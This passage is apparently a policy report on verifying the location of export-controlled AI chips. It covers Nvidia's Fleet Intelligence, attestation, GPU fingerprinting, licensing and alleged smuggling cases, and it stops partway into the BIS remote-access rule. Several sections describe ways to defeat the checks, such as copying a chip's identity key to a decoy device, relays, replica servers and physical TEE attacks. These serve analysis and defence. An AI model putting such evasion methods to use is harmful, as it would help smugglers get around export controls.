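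Nvidia went further on 30 November, when it said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

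Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. He also worried that the new American rules, which require export licences for Malaysia and four other countries, would slow business with customers who had already passed screening. For a seller in his position, the promise of future chips may be a stronger reason to cooperate than any feature of the software.

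The requirement is part of a larger compliance programme. On 17 November, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. In its statement of 30 November, it added the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. Nvidia was still considering outside candidates for the job. The chief security officer will now report directly to the chief executive, as will a new vice president for global intelligence. The vice president's team will assess the national-security risks of products, services and customers, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia did not name anyone responsible for reviewing Fleet Intelligence data or for acting on a suspicious location.

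Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by listing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check could help against smuggling and intermediaries, but not against remote access.

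Huang told Scott that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony, says that Nvidia developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. It adds that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia is committed to sharing information with the government. It does not describe how the tool locates a GPU, and it gives no figures for the tool's accuracy or the diversions it has exposed.

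### What coverage of 100,000 GPUs means

The service's use on over 100,000 GPUs is good evidence that it works on a large scale. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 12,500 servers running the agent and reporting to Nvidia, compared with two in Lucid's planned test.

Nvidia did not publish the total number of its chips in use, so the share that Fleet Intelligence covers can't be calculated from this figure, but it is probably small. Nvidia wrote in May that it had experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled to China through 2025 is equivalent to 290,000 H100s, nearly three times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. The comparison is rough because a Blackwell GPU counts as more than one H100.

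Nvidia also did not break the total down by country or chip generation. Some of the GPUs may be in the United States, where diversion to China is a different problem. Some may be Hopper or older models, whose identity the service cannot check by attestation. The number of GPUs outside the United States with a verified identity could therefore be much lower than 100,000.

To calculate a detection rate, Nvidia would need to know how many diverted GPUs the service had checked and how many of those it had flagged. It has published neither number, and the first would be hard to obtain. Until November 2026, most customers enrolled because they wanted the monitoring, and a company that was smuggling chips had little reason to enroll. If every enrolled GPU belongs to an honest operator, the service could cover ten million GPUs without detecting any diversion.

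The new requirement could make the enrolled group more informative by bringing in companies that would not have volunteered. It would still leave out buyers that are not neoclouds, including shell companies that claim to be buying chips for their own use.

### What Nvidia has not published

The announcement left several practical questions open, some of which Voltgrid News also lists:

- when the requirement starts, and whether it extends to GPUs that customers have already installed
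- which chip models it covers, and exactly which companies count as non-US neoclouds
- how the service calculates a location, and where Nvidia's servers are
- how accurate the locations are, and how often the service puts a GPU in the wrong country
- what happens to a provider that refuses, or whose GPUs stop reporting
- whether BIS will receive any data outside its audits
- whether anyone outside Nvidia has tested the system against attempts to deceive it

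Accuracy would be the easiest of these to settle. Honest operators know where their servers are, and Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Nvidia could compare those positions with its records and publish the median error and the share of servers that appear in the wrong country. Even if the service gave the wrong location for only 1% of about 12,500 servers, operators or BIS would have 125 false locations to sort out, although servers in the same data centre would often share an error.

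That comparison would not show how the system performs against someone trying to deceive it. To measure that, Nvidia would have to let outsiders run tests in which the operator deliberately misreports a server's location, and publish the share of false locations the system accepted. Lucid plans similar outside tests of its own system.

How much the requirement pressures providers will depend on the consequences of refusing. A neocloud waiting for its next shipment has a lot to lose if Nvidia stops selling to it. A company that has all the chips it wants may lose only its warranty or technical support, if it loses anything. Since the agent can't disable a GPU, Nvidia's influence over such a company is mostly commercial.

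### Who can see or change the data

The operator, Nvidia and BIS have very different kinds of access:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own servers' records and reports | Chooses which servers to enrol, runs the agent, controls the network connection and can remove servers |
| Nvidia | The telemetry its service receives | Runs the service and the attestation check, and signs reports |
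| BIS | Reports that others hand over, and whatever it learns in audits | Nothing in the system itself |

The operator has the most influence over what goes into Fleet Intelligence. It decides which servers to enrol, and since version 1.4.2 the agent on the operator's server has supplied the label for each machine's site. The label is useful for organising a fleet but is only the operator's claim. Operators can also create access keys for the service, one type of which lets the holder manage the inventory as well as view it.

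Operators can also remove servers, and since version 1.7 they can set the service to drop machines that stay offline for a chosen period. Nvidia anticipated that this could cause problems for audits, so the service logs the machines it removes automatically and keeps them in inventory reports. The release notes do not say whether the same is true of machines that an operator deletes by hand.

For regulators, the most useful feature is probably the signed inventory report. According to Nvidia's *Reports* guide, a customer can download its inventory with a digital signature from Nvidia, which anyone with Nvidia's public key can check. A valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, so an operator can't secretly change a country or delete a line before giving the report to BIS.

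But the signature does not prove that the information was true when it reached Nvidia. If the service has recorded the wrong city for a server, the signature is still valid. It also does not prove that the report is complete. Customers can limit a report to certain sites, groups or tags before downloading it, and servers they never enrolled are not in the system. To check for omissions, an auditor would have to know which filters the customer had used and compare the serial numbers with an independent list of the GPUs the customer had bought.

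Nvidia is in the best position to make that comparison, since it makes the chips and receives the telemetry. It may not always know the final owner, but it could at least look for serial numbers that have never appeared in the telemetry. It has not described any such check. BIS would depend on the operator for a report or on Nvidia for the underlying data, since Nvidia's documentation doesn't mention the agency having an account of its own.

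BIS would be trusting Nvidia to report on its own customers, which is a conflict of interest. The company sells the chips, runs the service that is supposed to detect their diversion and signs the reports. Its new compliance officers may still take the job seriously, and it has a lot to lose from another smuggling scandal. CSET proposed that a certified third party run the landmarks, partly to avoid this kind of conflict.

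### Cooperative customers and hostile owners

Most users of Fleet Intelligence have good reason to send accurate data. An operator that falsified its temperature readings might miss a failing GPU, and one that hid servers from the dashboard could not use it to monitor them. Nvidia could design the service assuming that whoever installs the agent wants it to work.

A company hiding a diversion controls the same server and network connection. It can leave the diverted GPUs out of the system. It can also change what the agent reports, since the agent is ordinary software on the company's own machine. The agent's code is open source, so customers can check that it is not spying on them, but this does not assure Nvidia that they are running it unchanged. The attestation that Nvidia describes covers the GPU's firmware, not the agent.

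Attestation limits what a dishonest owner of newer chips can do. As long as the identity key stays inside the GPU, the owner cannot report a Blackwell GPU that does not exist, or keep one reporting after selling it to someone who refuses to cooperate. But a cooperative buyer could keep the GPU signing its daily report from a new country. The signature would still be valid because it does not cover location. The service would detect the move only if its separate method of finding the location was hard to deceive. A landmark that timed a signed reply from the GPU would provide that protection, but Nvidia has not documented such a check.

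The service should work well for customers IAPS calls "minimally adversarial", who have little interest in cheating. It may also deter some of those it calls "covertly adversarial". A neocloud that sold enrolled servers to a smuggler would have to keep them reporting from the right place or explain why they had gone offline, and either could attract attention. The company may well decide not to take that risk, particularly if it wants to buy more chips.

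Nvidia's visits to customers' sites depend much less on the owner's software. An inspector can count the GPUs and compare their serial numbers with the records. Visiting every site every day would be too expensive, so Fleet Intelligence could help Nvidia choose which sites to visit first, such as one where a group of servers has gone offline or appears to have moved. Nvidia has announced both the visits and the software, but has not said whether it uses the software to decide where to send inspectors.

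## Key theft, hardware tampering and chips that do not answer

Timing exposes a relay only while the identity key stays inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if the owner can read the key, they can load it onto another device that runs the same protocol, leave that device at the permitted site and use the real chip elsewhere.

A relay in Singapore has to wait for a chip in Shenzhen to sign the challenge, but a device in Singapore with a copy of the chip's key can sign it locally and answer a nearby landmark in under a millisecond. The landmark then correctly measures the distance to the device instead of the chip. More landmarks, better calibration or a stricter speed limit would only locate the device more precisely.

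An ordinary processor can produce thousands of signatures a second, so one cheap computer holding the extracted keys could answer for a whole data centre. The main cost is extracting the keys, and since every chip has its own, the owner has to repeat the work for each one. If extraction cost $5,000 per chip, someone diverting 1,000 chips worth $30,000 each would add $5 million to a $30 million purchase, which a smuggler might well accept. If extraction usually destroyed the chip, it would be useless to a smuggler, who wants working chips. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a laboratory can extract a key at all, what each extraction costs and how often the chip survives.

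### What trusted hardware is built to resist

Nvidia fuses an identity key onto each GPU, according to its own documentation, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The design is meant to stop software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as reading data as it travels between the GPU and the rest of the server. The document lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

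Excluding physical attacks is sensible for confidential computing. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers of trusted hardware have given up resistance to physical attack for speed, so customers must trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. But under export control, the party guarding the machines is the one under suspicion. Researchers who build on the hardware often adopt the vendors' assumption that the machines are physically guarded. The attestation design *PAL*M* (2026), for example, treats the H100 as trusted and leaves physically swapped GPUs out of scope.

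The best-documented recent failures are in the processors beside the GPU. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server to defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could recover private signing keys, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers also forged an attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level.

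Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describe such physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix. Vendors do sometimes patch out-of-scope flaws. In December 2025, AMD patched another flaw that requires physical access, described in its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

An attacker could exploit a 2026 flaw in some AMD processors without physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious cloud host could use it to forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* notice lists firmware fixes and says that the attacker needs administrator privileges, which the owner of a server normally has.

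| Finding | Hardware affected | Access needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD server processors | Physical | Out of scope for both |
| AMD firmware flaw, 2025 | AMD server processors | Physical | Patched, though out of scope |
| AMD routing flaw, 2026 | Some AMD server processors | Administrator | Fixes issued or planned |

These findings affect Nvidia's GPUs indirectly. The TEE.fail researchers say, according to SecurityWeek, that their attack also breaks GPU attestation, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor. None of these accounts describes anyone extracting the GPU's own key, so the effect on a location check depends on which component the operator trusts. If the GPU itself signs the timed challenge, a forged processor report does not help the owner produce that signature. If the operator relies on software on the processor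 to confirm that the GPU is in the same server, the owner could forge that confirmation and keep the GPU in another country.

Much less is public about the accelerators themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies security weaknesses in Nvidia's system, which the researchers reported to the company. Only one component was open source, so they had to infer how some of the others worked. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most or all physical attacks on language-model systems so far have targeted ordinary chips, but considers attacks on accelerators made of several chiplets (smaller pieces of silicon joined in one package) equally realistic.

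No one has published a key extraction from an H100, but this is weak evidence that the key is safe. Tee and Happel point out that laboratory instruments for examining and altering chips could be used to extract it. O'Gara and colleagues add that these instruments are becoming cheaper, although the growing complexity of chips makes it harder to find the right part to attack.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced groups and states. Firms would mostly look for software flaws, and well-resourced groups could attempt selected physical attacks. A state could take individual chips apart in a specialised laboratory, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. An estimate of the cost per chip would strengthen that argument. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a weakness during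 design, packaging or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

### Identifying a GPU without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small differences left by the manufacturing process, so that there is no key to steal. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, that work in parallel; an H200 has 132. The test makes them race to read and increase a shared counter, and each records the number it finds there. These numbers show the order in which the processors reached the counter, which differs between GPUs. After many rounds, the software joins the numbers into a fingerprint.

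The landmark's challenge is a number called a seed, which determines which threads take part in each round and how long they wait before racing, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a GPU goes on sale, someone would record its fingerprints for many unpredictable seeds. A landmark would later send one of these seeds and compare the reply with the record. Each seed would be used only once.

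Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s rented through the marketplace vast.ai. They ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, or 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs supplied the registered fingerprints, and the other two served as later checks. The software compared each check with all the registered fingerprints for the same seed and chose the closest.

| Method | Correct GPU chosen | 95% confidence interval |
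|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly distinct fingerprints, so an owner can't simply replay an old reply.

Telling apart 24 GPUs of the same model is easier than what a regulator would need to do. The software always picked the closest of 24 known GPUs, whereas a landmark would have to check whether a reply was close enough to one particular GPU's record, and reject a GPU that nobody had registered. Repeated fingerprints from one GPU occasionally differed a lot, which makes it harder to set how close a match must be. A regulator would also have many more GPUs to tell apart. There are 276 pairs that the software could confuse among 24 GPUs, and about five billion among 100,000.

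The study did not test whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport, restarts or temperature changes, such as those from a new cooling system. It also included no attempts to imitate a GPU or make the test run faster. Tee and Happel list all of these as future work.

Alpay and Alpay address a small part of this with their own fingerprint, which measures memory delays. They kept one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and took a fingerprint about every minute. Each fingerprint had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. However, a six-hour test gives little evidence of how the fingerprint would hold up over years of use, and they did not test whether their method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

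Tee and Happel's test also takes too long for precise timing. A relay between Singapore and Shenzhen adds 26 ms, which is less than 1% of the test's 2.9 seconds. If the owner could speed up the test by 1%, or if honest runs varied by that much, the relay would be undetectable.

Registering a GPU for three years of daily checks would also take the manufacturer about seven hours, because each check uses up one seed and each of the 1,095 seeds needs eight recorded runs. Chips that customers already own could be registered only during a visit or over a connection that the owner controls.

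A regulator might combine the two methods, timing a quick signature and requesting the slower fingerprint separately. But if the key had been copied, a device in Singapore could provide the signature while the GPU in Shenzhen provided the fingerprint. The combination would still force the owner to keep the diverted GPU available for checks, so a smuggler could not copy the key and then sell the GPU to a buyer who would not cooperate with the checks.

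### Protecting the key

A chip can generate its own key pair and release only the public key, so neither the manufacturer nor a government that controls it has a copy of the private key. The chip can also avoid storing the private key permanently by using a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from manufacturing variations each time the device starts. This leaves less for an attacker to read when the power is off. The key still has to exist while the chip is signing, so an attack on a running chip might reveal it.

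O'Gara and colleagues prefer to derive such a key from the electrical properties of an enclosure around the hardware. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. Deriving the key only from the chip's memory does not protect the rest of the chip in this way.

O'Gara and colleagues define several similar terms for different levels of protection. A tamper-resistant design makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers, and a tamper-proof one stops all of them. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector quickly see that someone has interfered. A tamper-respondent one reacts by itself, for instance by erasing its keys when sensors detect an opening, as some commercial security modules already do.

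Most earlier research on tamper protection concerned smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts. A tamper-resistant enclosure must let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in, and it makes repairs harder. Sensors that need electricity may not protect a chip in storage or transit unless it has a backup battery. False alarms would also be costly. If each enclosure wrongly erased its key once in 20 years, a site with 10,000 of them would lose more than one chip a day.

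Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, rather than for hardware that nobody can break. This works best when inspectors can examine the chips. If a chip is smuggled abroad, no inspector will see its broken seal, though inspectors at the permitted site can find that the chip is missing.

### Finding and cancelling a copied key

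If two distant landmarks receive valid signatures from the same key at nearly the same time, someone has probably copied the key. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Tokyo send challenges at the same time and each receives a signed reply within 1 ms. Each reply must have come from within 150 km of its landmark, and the cities are thousands of kilometres apart, so no single chip could have sent both.

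This test works only if both copies answer, and the owner has a strong incentive to keep the diverted chip from contacting the landmarks. The duplicate might still show up in another service's records, for example if a new user asks Nvidia to check the chip's firmware, but the landmarks' operator would need access to those records to notice it. The signatures would not show which device was the original, so an inspector would have to find out.

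The operator can then revoke the key by no longer accepting its signatures. This helps when one chip's key is known to be stolen, but it doesn't stop the diverted chip from computing. It also works poorly against a flaw in a whole product line. The forged Intel attestation carried the highest trust rating, so nothing in it marked it as suspect, and new microcode can't repair the underlying weakness. Rejecting every processor of that type would stop the forgeries but also cut off all the honest owners.

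### Chips that never answer

A smuggler can avoid having to steal a key by never connecting the chip to a landmark, so key theft is worthwhile only if a missing reply has consequences. Attestation cannot force a chip to reply. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial of service out of scope, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can cut the power or refuse to run their test.

Many chips will also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. Some break, some sit in warehouses, and others run in data centres that their owners have cut off from the internet for security. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with these isolated sites as an open question and note that many leading AI developers want more isolation. Retired chips are another difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding location features to firmware as a well-defined technical task,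 but lists verifying that obsolete chips are out of use among the open-ended problems.

Suppose a registry contains 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are diverted and silent. If 4% of the other chips are also silent, about one silent chip in five is diverted. The pattern of silence may help separate diverted chips from the rest, because failures tend to affect a few chips at a time, while a diversion may silence an entire server or site. However, a move to a new building may also silence an entire server or site, and a patient smuggler could report chips as broken a few at a time.

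Semiconductor Engineering describes a check that might suit isolated sites, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. Moving one of them would make the check fail. The check doesn't reveal where the group is, so it would still pass if someone moved the whole group. Someone would also have to bring the results out of the isolated network.

### Reporting, inspecting and disabling

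The mildest response to a chip that does not reply is to require an explanation. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location data would stay with companies unless they had such evidence, and presents this as a privacy safeguard.

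A missing reply alone may not meet that standard, and a seller may be reluctant to accuse a good customer. A regulator could require owners to report each chip that they store, repair, disconnect or retire, and treat an unexplained failure to reply as a violation. This would catch careless owners and give investigators a false statement to pursue when a smuggler lies. The rule would cost little, but it relies on owners to file reports, which a shell company that has already dissolved won't do.

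An inspection can establish what happened to a chip that does not answer, and missing replies could help decide which sites to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They consider video inspections cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated video. On-site inspectors can also be deceived. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that smugglers have shown inspectors non-functional replica servers.

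An inspector could make replicas less useful by connecting a trusted computer directly to a sample of chips and having each produce a fresh signature and fingerprint. The test needs no internet connection, so it could also work at an isolated site. It would expose a small computer signing with hundreds of copied keys, because the GPUs those keys belong to would be missing. The drawbacks are the cost of travel, the owner's reluctance to let outsiders near sensitive systems, and the time a smuggler has to disappear before anyone arrives.

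Automatic disabling penalises a holder whose chip stops answering, even if nobody can find the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that resemble the 5G CATS leases but run out after a set amount of computation. The chip then slows down or stops. The authority signs each licence and includes the chip's identity number, so the licence works only on that chip. A serial number prevents the chip from accepting an old licence again. An operator could carry a licence into an isolated data centre by hand, but a regulator that required a location check for each renewal would still have to visit.

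Shorter licences limit what smugglers gain but expose honest customers to failures of the licensing service. A smuggler who diverts a chip just after renewing a 30-day licence can use it at full speed for a month. A one-day licence reduces that to a day, but a two-day failure of the licensing service then stops every honest customer's chips. A stolen licensing key would be worse, since the thief could authorise diverted chips anywhere.

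Disabling also fails if the owner has copied the chip's identity key. A device in Singapore that holds the copy passes the location check and receives a licence made out to the chip. The owner then sends the licence to the real chip in Shenzhen, which accepts it. Licences therefore solve the problem of chips that do not answer only to the extent that the key is secure.

The hardware for strong enforcement does not yet exist. Ansari reviews a design by Petrie that would spread thousands of small off-switches across a chip, each controlling an essential part of it. Even 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Chips already in use would not have such mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them fully would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

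The political objection may be harder to overcome than the technical one. Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Some have proposed requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked this out in detail. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) records that China's accusations cover remote shutdown as well as location tracking. If a government required kill switches, Nvidia could no longer deny that its chips have them.

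## What smuggling cases show about the value of location data

US prosecutors have described several diversions in enough detail for us to consider what a location check would have revealed, and when. Most of what follows is alleged in indictments and official statements about them, although one defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Alleged period | Alleged route from the United States to China | Charges |
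|---|---|---|---|
| Two men in California | October 2022 to July 2025 | Singapore and Malaysia | August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 to 2024 | Malaysia and Singapore | September 2026 |
| Men affiliated with Super Micro | 2024 to 2025 | Taiwan, then elsewhere in South-East Asia | March 2026 |

### Three alleged routes

The two men charged in August 2025, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, are Chinese nationals. They allegedly used a California company to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs without authorisation, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Rajaraman and colleagues report that the chips went through freight forwarders, firms that arrange shipping for others.

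Earthmade is a small server business near Los Angeles. Its owner, Greg Lui, allegedly smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China, and an FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds details from the indictment. Lui and others allegedly filed documents that named permissible buyers and destinations. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. One order was for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. Lui allegedly had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

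The Super Micro case is much larger. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server manufacturer; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. They allegedly directed a South-East Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer shipped many of them from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

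Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro said the indictment names neither the company nor its chief executive as a defendant (Gerut, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, 2026).

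Rajaraman and colleagues write that investigators reconstructed the California and Earthmade diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice cites encrypted messages and surveillance footage but does not say what first made investigators suspicious.

Some of these records look odd even without location data, because shipping companies do not usually spend $176 million on AI servers. A chip registry that listed a freight forwarder as the final owner would have given BIS a reason to ask questions before any landmark sent a challenge.

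### Would the chips have answered?

None of the chips could have been enrolled in Fleet Intelligence when they left for China, because Nvidia did not announce the software until December 2025. The Department of Justice dates the alleged exports in a separate Florida case from September 2023 to November 2025, also before the announcement. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States would not have covered a California reseller, and probably not a freight forwarder. It might have covered Company-1, depending on that company's business.

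It is unclear whether the chips ever went online in China, but the buyers had no reason to let them reply to a landmark server. A regulator could have relied only on the lack of replies as evidence.

A missing reply can signal a problem only after the first reply is due. If every server had to answer from its declared site within 60 days of delivery, the servers that allegedly left in late April to mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-July, roughly a month before the manufacturer audited Company-1. At about $280,000 each, the price of Earthmade's 27 servers, $510 million worth would be about 1,800 servers, and that many missing replies would be hard to explain as ordinary breakdowns.

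Location data from earlier orders would have been more useful. The Department of Justice says the scheme became "more brazen over time", which suggests that some of Company-1's earlier orders had also gone to China. Those servers would have been overdue for a location check before the $510 million of shipments left, and BIS or the manufacturer could have stopped further sales to the company.

By the same reasoning, if Earthmade's $176 million in trade had been spread evenly over the ten months, and missing replies had stopped sales after three months, about $120 million of it would not have happened. This assumes Lui could not have continued under another buyer's name, though shell companies make that easy.

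It also matters who receives the alert. Liaw was a senior vice president, and he and the others allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance team with false records. If alerts about missing replies had gone only to the company's sales staff, the accused might have explained them away. A landmark operator that reported directly to BIS would have been harder for company insiders to deceive.

### Replica servers

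A missing reply would have prompted someone to visit Company-1, but the defendants had allegedly prepared for this by putting thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. The manufacturer's auditors visited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the replicas for a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded them unpacking the machines and using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

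Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present against names submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

Someone can move a sticker onto a replica server, but the replica has no identity key, so requesting signatures from a few of the servers on the spot would have exposed the deception within minutes.

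Servers in storage have no power, so they cannot reply to landmarks, and Company-1's cover story was that its servers were in storage. If a regulator had accepted that as a reason for not replying, the missing replies would not have prompted an investigation. Honest customers also store servers, for example while waiting for a new data centre to get electricity, so a 60-day deadline would flag some of them too. But a customer would find it much harder to justify storing a large share of $2.5 billion of fast-ageing hardware for months.

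Testing a stored server also means powering it up, and a machine with eight GPUs can need more electricity than an ordinary warehouse socket supplies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest avoiding this problem by having the auditor demand, at short notice, that the owner send back a few randomly chosen chips. They rate this check's likely effectiveness as high, though no export regulator uses it yet. Company-1 could not have returned chips that were already in China without getting them back from the buyer.

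### Between export and first power-on

In all three cases, the servers were allegedly diverted before anyone installed them at their declared destination. An unpowered chip can travel from a factory in California through Kuala Lumpur to a data centre in China without missing a check. Delay checks have the best chance of catching a chip that has been responding from one place and then moves, but the chips in these cases never started responding.

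By the time a first reply is overdue, the chips may have been in China for weeks. The alert can help stop the next shipment or give investigators a lead, but it probably won't help them recover the hardware.

US authorities have used physical trackers to watch some shipments during this gap. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters (*U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*) that officials had secretly placed trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

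A tracker does not depend on the chip to work, and it can reveal a diversion while there is time to intercept the goods. But a tracker hidden in the packaging stays with the box when the server is removed, and Company-1 allegedly had its servers repacked. The tracker would still have shown investigators where the repacking took place. Officials also have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it. Reuters could not establish how often they use trackers, and putting one in with every server would be impractical.

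Trackers and delay checks therefore cover different parts of a chip's life. A registry could connect the two by recording when each server left the factory, when it arrived and when its first reply was due. Even without a tracker, a long gap between arrival and the first reply would stand out.

Screening buyers can stop a diversion before any chips ship. In a second case involving Super Micro servers, prosecutors allege that three people planned from mid-2023 to send Nvidia GPUs to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no GPUs from Nvidia. If that is right, a location check would not have helped.

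### Smaller routes, and what known cases leave out

Investigators outside government have found other routes in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group in Washington that investigates illicit trade, identified three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China:

| Route | What C4ADS found | What a location check might add |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | A few missing replies, easy to mistake for breakdowns |
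| Re-export through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, 2023 to 2025 | Missing replies from the declared sites |
| Companies with opaque ownership | One importer, Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion of imports, 2022 to 2025 | Whether its chips are where it says, but not who controls the company |

The 50 shipments averaged $268,000, about the price of one of Earthmade's servers. Diversions of this size would be hard to detect from silence alone, unless the registry showed that many customers of the same reseller had each lost a server. The universities bought their chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials, so the purchases also left little paperwork.

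C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents. Criminal cases also undercount smuggling, since they include only the smugglers whom investigators caught. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes apparently legitimate companies, transit points in South-East Asia and relabelled goods across five prosecutions. These may be the most common methods, or only the ones that leave the most evidence in American records.

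A rough calculation suggests that the known cases account for only part of the smuggling. If every server Company-1 bought had gone to China, and each had eight GPUs and cost the same as Earthmade's, the two cases together would account for about 80,000 GPUs. That is just over a quarter of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled to China through 2025, and 5% of its highest. The true share could be higher or lower, because newer GPUs cost more but each counts as more than one H100.

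The known cases therefore cannot show what fraction of smuggling a location check would catch. Investigators also eventually solved these cases without one, so location data could mainly have saved time. It might have been worth more in undiscovered cases, but the indictments provide no evidence either way.

### Remote rental and the November 2026 rule

A restricted company can use chips without moving them. It can rent servers in Malaysia, send them its data and program over the internet, and download the trained model. The chips stay at their registered site and pass every location check, because the checks don't time the customer's connection.

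The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on remote access to American AI technology on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

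The text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has several parts that bear on location:

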